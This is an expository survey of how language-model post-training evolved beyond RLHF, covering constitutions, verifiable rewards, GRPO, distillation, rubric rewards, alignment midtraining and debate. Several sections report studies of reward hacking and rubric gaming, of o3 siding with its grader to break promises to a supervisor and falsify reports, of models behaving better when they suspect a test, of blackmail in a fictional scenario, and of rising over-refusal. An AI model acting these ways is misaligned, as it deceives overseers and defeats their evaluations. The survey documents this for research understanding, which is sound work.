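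Anthropic's constitutions have moved in a similar direction. The first one for Claude, published in May 2023, was a list of short principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) notes that some of its material came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The January 2026 version is a long essay that mostly explains why Anthropic wants each kind of behavior, with strict rules for a few extreme cases. The core of the 2022 method was ranking answers by written principles. Anthropic said that Claude uses the new constitution to rank possible answers and also to write other training data, including sample conversations and texts that help a model understand the constitution.

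OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups the guidance under five values, the most basic of which is faithfulness to what people intend, and drops many detailed rules about style. OpenAI argued that more capable models need judgement in situations the rules don't cover, and said it was exploring ways to teach them the reasons for its principles. The document alone doesn't show how far OpenAI has carried out this plan for training.

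### Training toward beneficial traits

A few months earlier, in June 2026, OpenAI had tested one way of training for broad values in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. The paper listed 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in one of twelve fields, such as medicine, law or engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the assistant cited earlier is real, and a good answer must clearly retract the claim and avoid inventing another source.

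The researchers replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained for the same amount on the normal mix alone. The new model scored higher on 44 of 53 tests of honesty, safety and related behavior, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The gains were statistically significant on 30 tests and the losses on three. Training on health conversations alone also improved results in other areas. On programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the score for avoiding the cheat rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

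Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether the conversations or the rewards had caused the improvement. The model rewarded for the traits had improved on seven of ten representative tests. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, the model didn't improve significantly on any of the ten. This is direct evidence that what a judge looks for can matter more than the examples it judges. It also counts against the idea that rewarding helpfulness, the main aim of early RLHF, is enough to make a model honest.

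The training also made the model refuse more requests, from 13.2% to 23.9% in the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% of everyday requests. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, since the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered. But on the 16 tests built from real user traffic, the average gain was only 3.6 points, so some of the improvement may depend on the situation looking like a test.

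OpenAI didn't release its data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL*, an open replication in December. They started with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that, according to OpenAI, has 20.9 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion at a time. They trained it with GRPO for 100 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step, for a total of about 51,000 answers. They reproduced the main results. The model showed more of the traits in fields it hadn't trained on, did better on alignment tests, and resisted prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona.

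The same method had much weaker effects on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. OpenAI's earlier training may also have made GPT-OSS-20B more receptive to this kind of training. No one has yet separated these explanations, and so far the method has worked well only on OpenAI's models.

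### What developers say about human feedback

System cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and safety tests, give little detail about who judged the model's answers. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists reinforcement learning from both human feedback and AI feedback among its methods. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 gives more detail about safety training, in which the reward combined a model fitted to human preferences with a "critic", a language model that graded answers against written criteria. Both companies had therefore added AI feedback while continuing to use human feedback.

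OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentions data from users and human trainers. It also says OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. It doesn't report how much of the overall reward came from people's comparisons.

None of these three documents gives the number of human comparisons, the ratio of human to AI labels, or the weight of either in the final reward. In OpenAI's research on beneficial traits, 95% of the training mix was "standard" data, and OpenAI similarly doesn't explain what that data rewarded. Outsiders can tell that Anthropic and Google still used human feedback in 2025, but not whether it was still important to the finished models.

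### How much of RLHF these methods left behind

The methods differ in how many of the five layers they change.

| Layer | Constitutional AI | Character training | Deliberative alignment | Beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Imitation, then reinforcement learning against a reward model | Training with a reward model | Imitation of reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
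| Source of judgement | AI for harm, people for helpfulness | The model itself | A model that has read the policy | Written criteria for each conversation |
| Form of the signal | Pairs | Rankings | A score | Marks on several criteria |
| Aim | A judge's approval | A judge's approval | A judge's approval | A judge's approval |
| Main evaluation | Crowd-workers' preferences | Researchers' checks | Safety tests | 53 tests of behavior |

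Human labelers were easy to replace for some purposes. Anthropic used AI feedback instead of human labels for harmfulness within a month of ChatGPT's release, before most companies had adopted RLHF, so an early lead didn't lock in human judgement of harm. It is less clear whether it locked in human judgement of helpfulness. Lee's results suggest that AI labels could have replaced human ones for simple tasks by 2023, yet Anthropic and Google still reported using human feedback two years later. They may have kept it because people catch mistakes that AI judges miss, or out of habit, and the system cards don't give enough detail to tell which.

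Pairwise comparisons and rankings stayed in use after AI feedback began replacing the people who first supplied them. Caputo offers a reason to keep concrete cases alongside principles. He compares models to judges in court, who learn what general rules mean from earlier decisions. On that analogy, a labeled comparison works like a precedent that shows how to apply "be helpful" and "avoid harm" when they conflict, which the principles alone can't settle. Beneficial-trait training gets much of the same detail from criteria written separately for each conversation, so the cases don't have to be pairs.

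Opinions differ on the methods' aims. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* calls trait training fundamentally different from Anthropic's constitutional method. The two differ in what they reward and how they score it, but both raise the probability of answers that a judge approves of. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) groups RLHF with constitutional AI because both optimize a model toward a fixed statement of human values. He argues that any such statement will stop fitting the world as AI changes it. For example, users might come to trust an assistant trained to ask for consent so much that they agree to things they would otherwise refuse. Spizzirri objects to fixed statements, not to written values as such. Anthropic and OpenAI do revise their statements, but a revision affects a model only after the company retrains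 it.

Some experiments support the view that written reasons change what a model learns. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents explaining why certain behavior was desirable. These models behaved better in new situations than models that had only seen examples of the behavior, and some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. An earlier Anthropic experiment found that even the single principle "do what's best for humanity" partly reduced faults that nobody had listed. A model that only copied approved answers wouldn't be expected to generalize this way.

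The opposing worry is that a model might learn what its grader rewards and treat the written reasons as clues to that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures this by training two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents imply that graders reward one coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the second copy's documents reverse the two. If the first copy then uses the first style in 70% of its programs and the second copy uses it in 40%, the model favors the grader's preference by 30 points. A negative difference would mean that it favors the leadership's preference.

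In a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. It also grew in tests of honesty, where whether the model kept a promise to its supervisor depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward in a late version than in an early one. In another case, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones.

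These results don't show that models trained on constitutions behave well only to please a judge, because the run left out the training that is supposed to prevent this. The trend may also not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and didn't find the effect. But Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of it in models from Anthropic, which relies heavily on written principles. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, and its card for Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its training environment for reward.

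An earlier study had found both effects in the same model. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, used deliberative alignment to teach o3 principles against covert rule-breaking. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and it behaved better when it thought so. Learning the principles evidently changed its behavior, but some of the change depended on its belief that it was being tested.

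## Verifiable rewards, rubrics and the training recipes of 2025 and 2026

Constitutions and lists of traits changed what a judge looks for, but the reward still depended on the judge's opinion. In mathematics and programming, a program can often set the reward instead, by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against a set of tests. Ai2 gave this approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in its November 2024 work on Tülu 3. Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train R1, a model that reasons at length before answering.

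R1's reward for these tasks depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output had the required format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it surprising that DeepSeek did not need to score intermediate reasoning steps. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that scoring each step would have given the model more ways to exploit the reward.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

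GRPO replaces PPO's value model, a second large model, with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. If $G$ answers earn rewards $R_1$ to $R_G$, the score that answer $i$ contributes to training, called its advantage, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If seven of the eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.38, while the wrong one has −2.65. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the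 problem.

Developers therefore look for problems that a model solves only some of the time. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes choosing problems that the previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could. Z.ai generated 32 answers to each problem. It kept PPO's limit on the size of each update, so training stops making a word in a good answer more likely once it is 1.28 times as likely as before. But it removed the KL penalty to speed up training. Removing the penalty is less risky when answers are scored by a correctness check than by a reward model.

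### What a program can and cannot check

The developers of Mellum 2 chose RLVR over RLHF because a program could check the responses to every prompt in their training data. This meant they had no reward model whose errors could drown out the useful signal, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). Programmatic checks also let developers train for longer before overoptimization sets in.

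In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA describes RLVR as the main stage of reinforcement learning for a 120-billion-parameter model. The stage covered 21 kinds of task, including mathematics, code, science, puzzles, chat and safety. Training on all of them together gave steady gains, but training on one kind alone made the model much worse at others.

The term RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) has become about as loose as RLHF. It is misleading when applied to chat or safety, which no program can fully check. NVIDIA used a reward model trained on human preferences throughout its "verifiable" training stage, so that stage already included some RLHF. Z.ai used judge models to mark some reasoning answers right or wrong.

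A program can detect that a model refused a request, but it can't decide whether the model should have. Some safety problems, though, have a part that a program can check. For its model *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA created tasks that required reading a document in which an attacker had hidden an instruction. Obeying the instruction meant calling a particular tool, so a program could tell whether the model had obeyed.

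Even questions with known answers can involve a value judgment. NVIDIA rewarded a version of Ultra for declining to answer when it was unsure. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$. Guessing earns more on average than declining only if the chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% when $c$ is 1 and 75% when $c$ is 3. An answer key can't determine which threshold is better for users. NVIDIA adjusted the reward during training to balance accuracy against invented answers.

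Tone and advice are even more a matter of judgement. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on them in a separate general stage, which aimed to improve correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on tasks such as writing and role-playing. This stage combined fixed rules with two kinds of reward model. One gives a single score, which is efficient but easy to exploit. The other uses a language model to write an assessment, which is harder to exploit but less consistent. Z.ai also included answers written by human experts, because models trained only on other models' text tended to become wordy and formulaic. The first step of InstructGPT had also used human-written answers.

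### Nine recipes compared

The table lists the main stages of post-training in order. "Imitation" means training on example answers, whoever or whatever wrote them.

| Model | Stages | Where human preferences enter |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Imitation; PPO against a reward model | People's comparisons train the reward model |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Six rounds of imitation and DPO | People's comparisons train DPO and a reward model that selects example answers |
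| Tülu 3 (2024) | Imitation; DPO; RLVR | Indirectly, through GPT-4o's judgements of answers |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Imitation; RLVR; more imitation; RLVR combined with reward models | In the last stage, through reward models for helpfulness and safety |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Imitation; DPO; RLVR | Indirectly, since many pairs simply prefer a strong model's answer to a weak model's |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | Imitation; reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use; distillation | In the general stage, through reward models and human-written answers |
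| DeepSeek V4 (2026) | Specialists trained by imitation and GRPO; distillation into one model | Possibly through a reward model for tasks that are hard to check |
| Nemotron 3 Super (April 2026) | Imitation; RLVR; software engineering; RLHF | Through a reward model, during RLVR and again in the final stage |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | Imitation; RLVR; two rounds of distillation from specialists | Through reward models that select example chats and train some of the specialists |

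In 2022, all of the reward for reinforcement learning came from human comparisons. By 2025, at most part of it did, and in several recipes a language model made the comparisons instead of people. None of the four recipes from 2026 combines PPO with a reward model that returns a single number, as the original method did.

DeepSeek V4 is the hardest to classify. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a technical commentary, describes a reward model that writes out its assessment on hard-to-check tasks. Kili Technology, which sells data labeling, reports that this reduced the need for large-scale human annotation. Neither account establishes how much human judgement remained.

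The two Nemotron models are a better test of whether RLHF was disappearing, since the same company trained them about two months apart. NVIDIA ended Super's reinforcement learning with a separate RLHF stage, meant to improve instruction-following and general conversation quality. For Ultra, it instead trained a chat specialist through several rounds of RLHF, then transferred that specialist's behavior to the main model. It also added RLHF data while training an instruction-following specialist, to keep that model from overfitting to its tasks and losing its general helpfulness. The imitation stage also used preferences, because NVIDIA used a reward model to choose the best of several answers for the example chats.

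NVIDIA thus merged the final stage into other parts of the pipeline, and it put more effort into the reward model. Larger policies had become better at exploiting weaknesses in smaller reward models, so NVIDIA built a new one from Ultra and trained it on more data. The new reward model can judge answers by written principles, which let the team correct a weakness by changing the principles instead of retraining the model. If NVIDIA had been keeping RLHF only out of habit, it could easily have dropped it during this reorganization.

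### Distillation from several teachers

In distillation, one model learns from another. The simplest form is imitation of the teacher's answers. In on-policy distillation, the model in training, called the student, writes an answer itself, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each word. The score for the word at position $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

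where $y_t$ is the word and $s_t$ is the prompt and the answer so far. If the student gave a word a 10% chance and the teacher gives it 40%, the score is 1.39 and training makes the word more likely. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.30. GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole answer, but this method can correct a single bad step. It also needs only one answer per prompt, because the teacher provides the standard of comparison.

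Developers use on-policy distillation to combine skills that interfere with one another. Later stages of GLM-5's training had eroded abilities from earlier ones, so Z.ai used saved copies of the model from those earlier stages as teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from several teachers. DeepSeek trained separate expert models for different fields and merged them into V4 this way.

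Distillation can also come before reinforcement learning. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that distilling a small model for personal devices from a larger one before reinforcement learning consistently gave better results than going straight from imitation to reinforcement learning.

NVIDIA trained more than ten teachers for Ultra, because its RLVR stage covered so many fields that each batch contained few examples of any one. The results were uneven:

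| Test | Before distillation | After two rounds | Specialist teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (GDPval) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Long conversations (MultiChallenge) | 60.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Expert exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

A teacher model can only give feedback on what the student model writes, so it has little chance to reward the reasoning an exam question requires if the student rarely tries it. For office work, NVIDIA first trained the student briefly on examples from the teacher's own training. Without that step, the student scored only 35.3.

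Preferences can pass through this process even though its last stage uses no comparisons or reward model. In the earlier example, RLHF raised a model's rate of agreement with a false belief from 20% to 40%. If that model teaches a student that still agrees 20% of the time, the word scores sum to a positive total for agreeing answers and a negative one for corrections, so the student learns to agree more often. If the teacher is the exact solution to the RLHF objective and the student starts as that objective's reference model, each total equals DPO's implied reward divided by $\beta$.

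That is an idealized case, and NVIDIA's main distillation results don't include a test of what people prefer in conversation. They show that the student learned skills from its teachers, so it probably learned conversational manners too, but nobody has measured how much. Separate teachers also make RLHF easier to remove. A company could find out with little effort what preference training still contributes by leaving out the chat teacher and keeping the rest.

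### Rubric rewards

Rubrics are the main attempt to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks without asking for an overall preference. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, and a language model, called the verifier, decides whether an answer meets each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

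Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, negative for faults, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier finds that the criterion applies and 0 otherwise. Suppose a user reports chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for naming possible causes and −2 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. An answer that advises emergency care, names no causes and recommends no drug earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

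Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the verdicts but were not used in training.

With the weaker verifier, the model increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. Among medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged newly met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

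The rubrics caused a second problem that better verification didn't solve. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, panel members using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

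The likely reason is that a rubric can easily list what an answer should contain but can't list every way it might go wrong. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The trained model met more of the first kind and slightly fewer of the second, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims. HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians, has a similar though smaller imbalance, so the risk extends beyond machine-written rubrics.

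This evidence is limited because every judge was a language model and the researchers ran each setting only once. They also didn't test whether changing the balance of the criteria would fix the problem. The 78.4% reflects the panel's preference, and the panel could be wrong about which answers are better. But the drop in factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar decline and tested a partial remedy. As they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 67.5% and then fell by about 22 points, while the score from the training judge kept rising. They then hid a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. Hiding about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from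 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much to run as the training judge, which explains why developers don't just train against the stronger one.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge and tested whether a model would find them, which it did in six of eight settings. When the judge gave a bonus to answers containing self-praise, training on an instruction-following dataset lowered the model's score on a separate instruction test from 31.7 to 23.7, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. The model's score on ArenaHard, a preference test, went from 10.3 to 10.5 with the bonus, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the decline.

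### Learning to please the grader

A model can't raise its score through flattery when a program checks its answers against a key, but it can still cheat. In NVIDIA's software engineering tasks, the model had to fix a bug in a real project, and later versions of the project contained the correct fix. NVIDIA deleted those versions from the files and blocked attempts to download them so that the model couldn't copy the solution.

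A model might also learn a general habit of working out what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this habit in four checkpoints from the o3 training run without safety training. They gave two copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs about the grader.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The researchers trained one copy of the model on documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained the other copy on documents implying that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task finished.

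| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested the model on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Its choices between those other authorities changed much less, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to anything in the documents. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

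To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority. The test usually identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader. The researchers also tested a version of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat. It shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Training another model, Kimi K2.5, to cheat raised its shift only from 2 points to 15.

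Højmark and colleagues suspect that rewarding outcomes is the main cause, because predicting the grader helps on almost any task. Their study doesn't include a similar training run based on human preferences, so it can't show whether verifiable rewards encourage the habit more than RLHF does. It does show that replacing the human judge doesn't reliably stop a model from trying to score well with its judge. The late version of o3 sometimes reasoned explicitly about what would pass, much as a sycophantic model adjusts its answer to what a rater would like.

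### Which layers changed

The training algorithm changed most. GRPO and distillation replaced PPO within about three years of ChatGPT's release, and companies with working PPO systems could switch too. The source of feedback changed almost as much. Programs checked the outputs that could be verified automatically, and models graded much of the rest. People still wrote examples and supplied the comparisons used to train some reward models.

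The form of the reward signal now varies by task. Answers in mathematics and code are scored as right or wrong, and rubrics score separate criteria, but NVIDIA's reward model still compares two answers side by side. Evaluation varies in a similar way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares models head to head on Chinese writing, where the aim is still to satisfy a judge. On reports, V4-Pro won 350 of 527 comparisons against Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost 162.

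These recipes come mostly from developers that publish their models, and the closed laboratories may work differently. Open developers can copy a good conversational style from other models. The example chats for Nemotron 3 Ultra came from GLM-5. A company that trains the most capable model has fewer models worth copying, and if it also runs a popular chatbot, it has user feedback that open developers lack. Closed laboratories may therefore rely on human preferences more than the table suggests. They clearly also use a great deal of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, as the o3 run shows, but they don't publish how they divide training between the two.

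## Whether better methods were available and passed over

Developers dropped PPO within about three years, but mostly for methods that still fit the usual sequence of pretraining, imitation and reward. Lock-in would have been an avoidable error, in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, if developers had also passed over a better method that didn't fit this sequence. Showing that would require evidence that the method worked, that developers could have known this, that switching was feasible, and that they stayed away because RLHF was established. The most likely candidates are methods that build good behavior into pretraining, debate between models, assistance games, and Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI".

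### Preferences in pretraining

RLHF corrects a model after it has learned to imitate internet text, including the insults. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made the correction during pretraining instead. In their best method, conditional training, an automatic scorer marks each sentence of the training text as good or bad, and the model learns to predict the text together with its marks. Users then begin each prompt with the "good" mark, which makes the model less likely to produce bad text even though it has learned from it.

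Korbak and colleagues tested this on avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal details and following a Python style guide. Their models had only 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also beat ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback. The score for leaking personal details was 0.0013 with feedback throughout training, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half and 0.0023 with feedback only in the last tenth.

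The main extra computation is running the scorer over all the training text, which the researchers considered small next to pretraining. A developer that changes its mind about what counts as good also has to repeat much of the pretraining, whereas it can redo post-training in days or weeks.

These results don't show that conditional training beats RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left those runs out because they did worse than supervised fine-tuning, which is common when PPO is badly tuned. The scorers also detected specific faults, so the experiments didn't test whether conditional training makes a model more helpful.

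Developers did test the idea. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), published the same month, tested toxicity labels written as numbers or as plain instructions. Google, a leading developer, had tried a version of the method within months. Its 2023 report on its PaLM 2 model, which Korbak and colleagues also cite, described good results on toxicity from marking only a fraction of the pretraining data.

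### Documents about well-behaved AI

Later researchers added new text instead of labels. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues had language models write millions of documents about AI systems that face a high-stakes choice and act well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The researchers then asked the model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

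| Pretraining data | Bad choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

Both the ordinary model and the one with added documents then went through the same imitation training and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added documents. Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training kept most of the benefit, so the method can be tried with much less computing. The models with added documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average on tests of ability.

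The comparison with post-training is limited evidence for the documents, because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, while the scenarios tested deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues also did not use reinforcement learning, which all the leading developers rely on.

Anthropic now uses a version of this method, training Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AI before reinforcement learning. In one experiment in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues used such texts to cut a model's blackmail rate in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. The LessWrong post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* welcomed the news as the adoption of an idea its writer had promoted for a couple of years and traced to Korbak's paper. Commenters objected that Anthropic adds the documents after pretraining, in a stage often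 called midtraining.

The three years between Korbak's paper and Anthropic's account are the best evidence that RLHF's position delayed something useful. Kutasov and colleagues write that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, the "vast majority" of its data for helpful, honest and harmless behavior was ordinary RLHF data from chats without tool use. That data had been enough for chatbots, but it left gaps once Claude began acting as an agent. The reward model Anthropic used for RLHF also did poorly with agents. When the researchers used it to select good examples of an agent resisting temptation, the examples worked even less well than those chosen by a language model following instructions. This resembles Arthur's FORTRAN case.

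But Anthropic noticed the problem and changed its training, and much of the remedy was better post-training. About 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas reduced bad behavior as much as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test did. Adding descriptions of tools to the existing reinforcement learning tasks also helped, even though the tasks didn't need them.

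Other tests of midtraining have given mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues showed that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they are first trained on different documents. In *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026), Cho, Tice and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents based on Anthropic's constitution. It blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often than a control model. That gain survived later fine-tuning, but gains on tests that put the model under pressure did not. The researchers did not give another model the same content during fine-tuning, so midtraining may not have been necessary.

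*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found the effect easy to undo. The researchers trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter when assigning ships, even at the expense of profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same ship. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples were changed to favor profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. In a smaller model trained by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, the documents raised charter-following by only 8 points.

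If researchers still disagree in 2026 about how much midtraining adds, developers in 2023 could hardly have known that it was better than their existing methods. Midtraining also works alongside post-training, so developers who did not use it would have passed over a supplement to RLHF, not a replacement for it.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, who built OpenAI's team for applying RLHF to language, and his colleagues proposed a training method called debate. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, a judge picks the more convincing side, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that a judge who couldn't find a mistake alone would recognize it once an opponent pointed it out. Debate changes what the judge sees before deciding, but it still trains each model to win the judge's approval.

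The best training experiment so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model wrote a solution, and a second copy criticized it. The judge then voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. If six votes favored the solution, for example, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The judge never saw the right answers, but the researchers used them to monitor the training.

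| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critic's reply | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Later in training, accuracy fell with the judge alone while the reward kept rising, but with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task with no answer key, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training, so avoiding that decline is worth more than two points of accuracy.

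Training with debate was slower, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and spent half of each batch training the critic. Without a length limit, the critic learned to overwhelm the judge with long replies and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues capped criticisms at 150 words, which prevented this but also restricted useful explanations. They present the work as research and don't report using debate to train a released model.

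Debate can also help people judge answers more accurately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 participants on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a second condition, meant to represent RLHF, one model argued for an assigned answer that might be wrong, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This condition represents RLHF unfavorably, since RLHF raters usually compare two answers. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the second change could be due to chance.

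Developers had less reason to adopt debate when RLHF was spreading. Carro and colleagues recount that short debates in 2022 failed to help judges answer questions about a text. A 2023 study found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4 as the debater. In 2024, debate between models helped when they could read a text hidden from the judge, but not consistently otherwise. Another study found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. So for several years the models may have been too weak for debate to work, however much developers invested in it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in skill, but success fell in all four as the supervised model grew stronger.

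### Assistance games and Scientist AI

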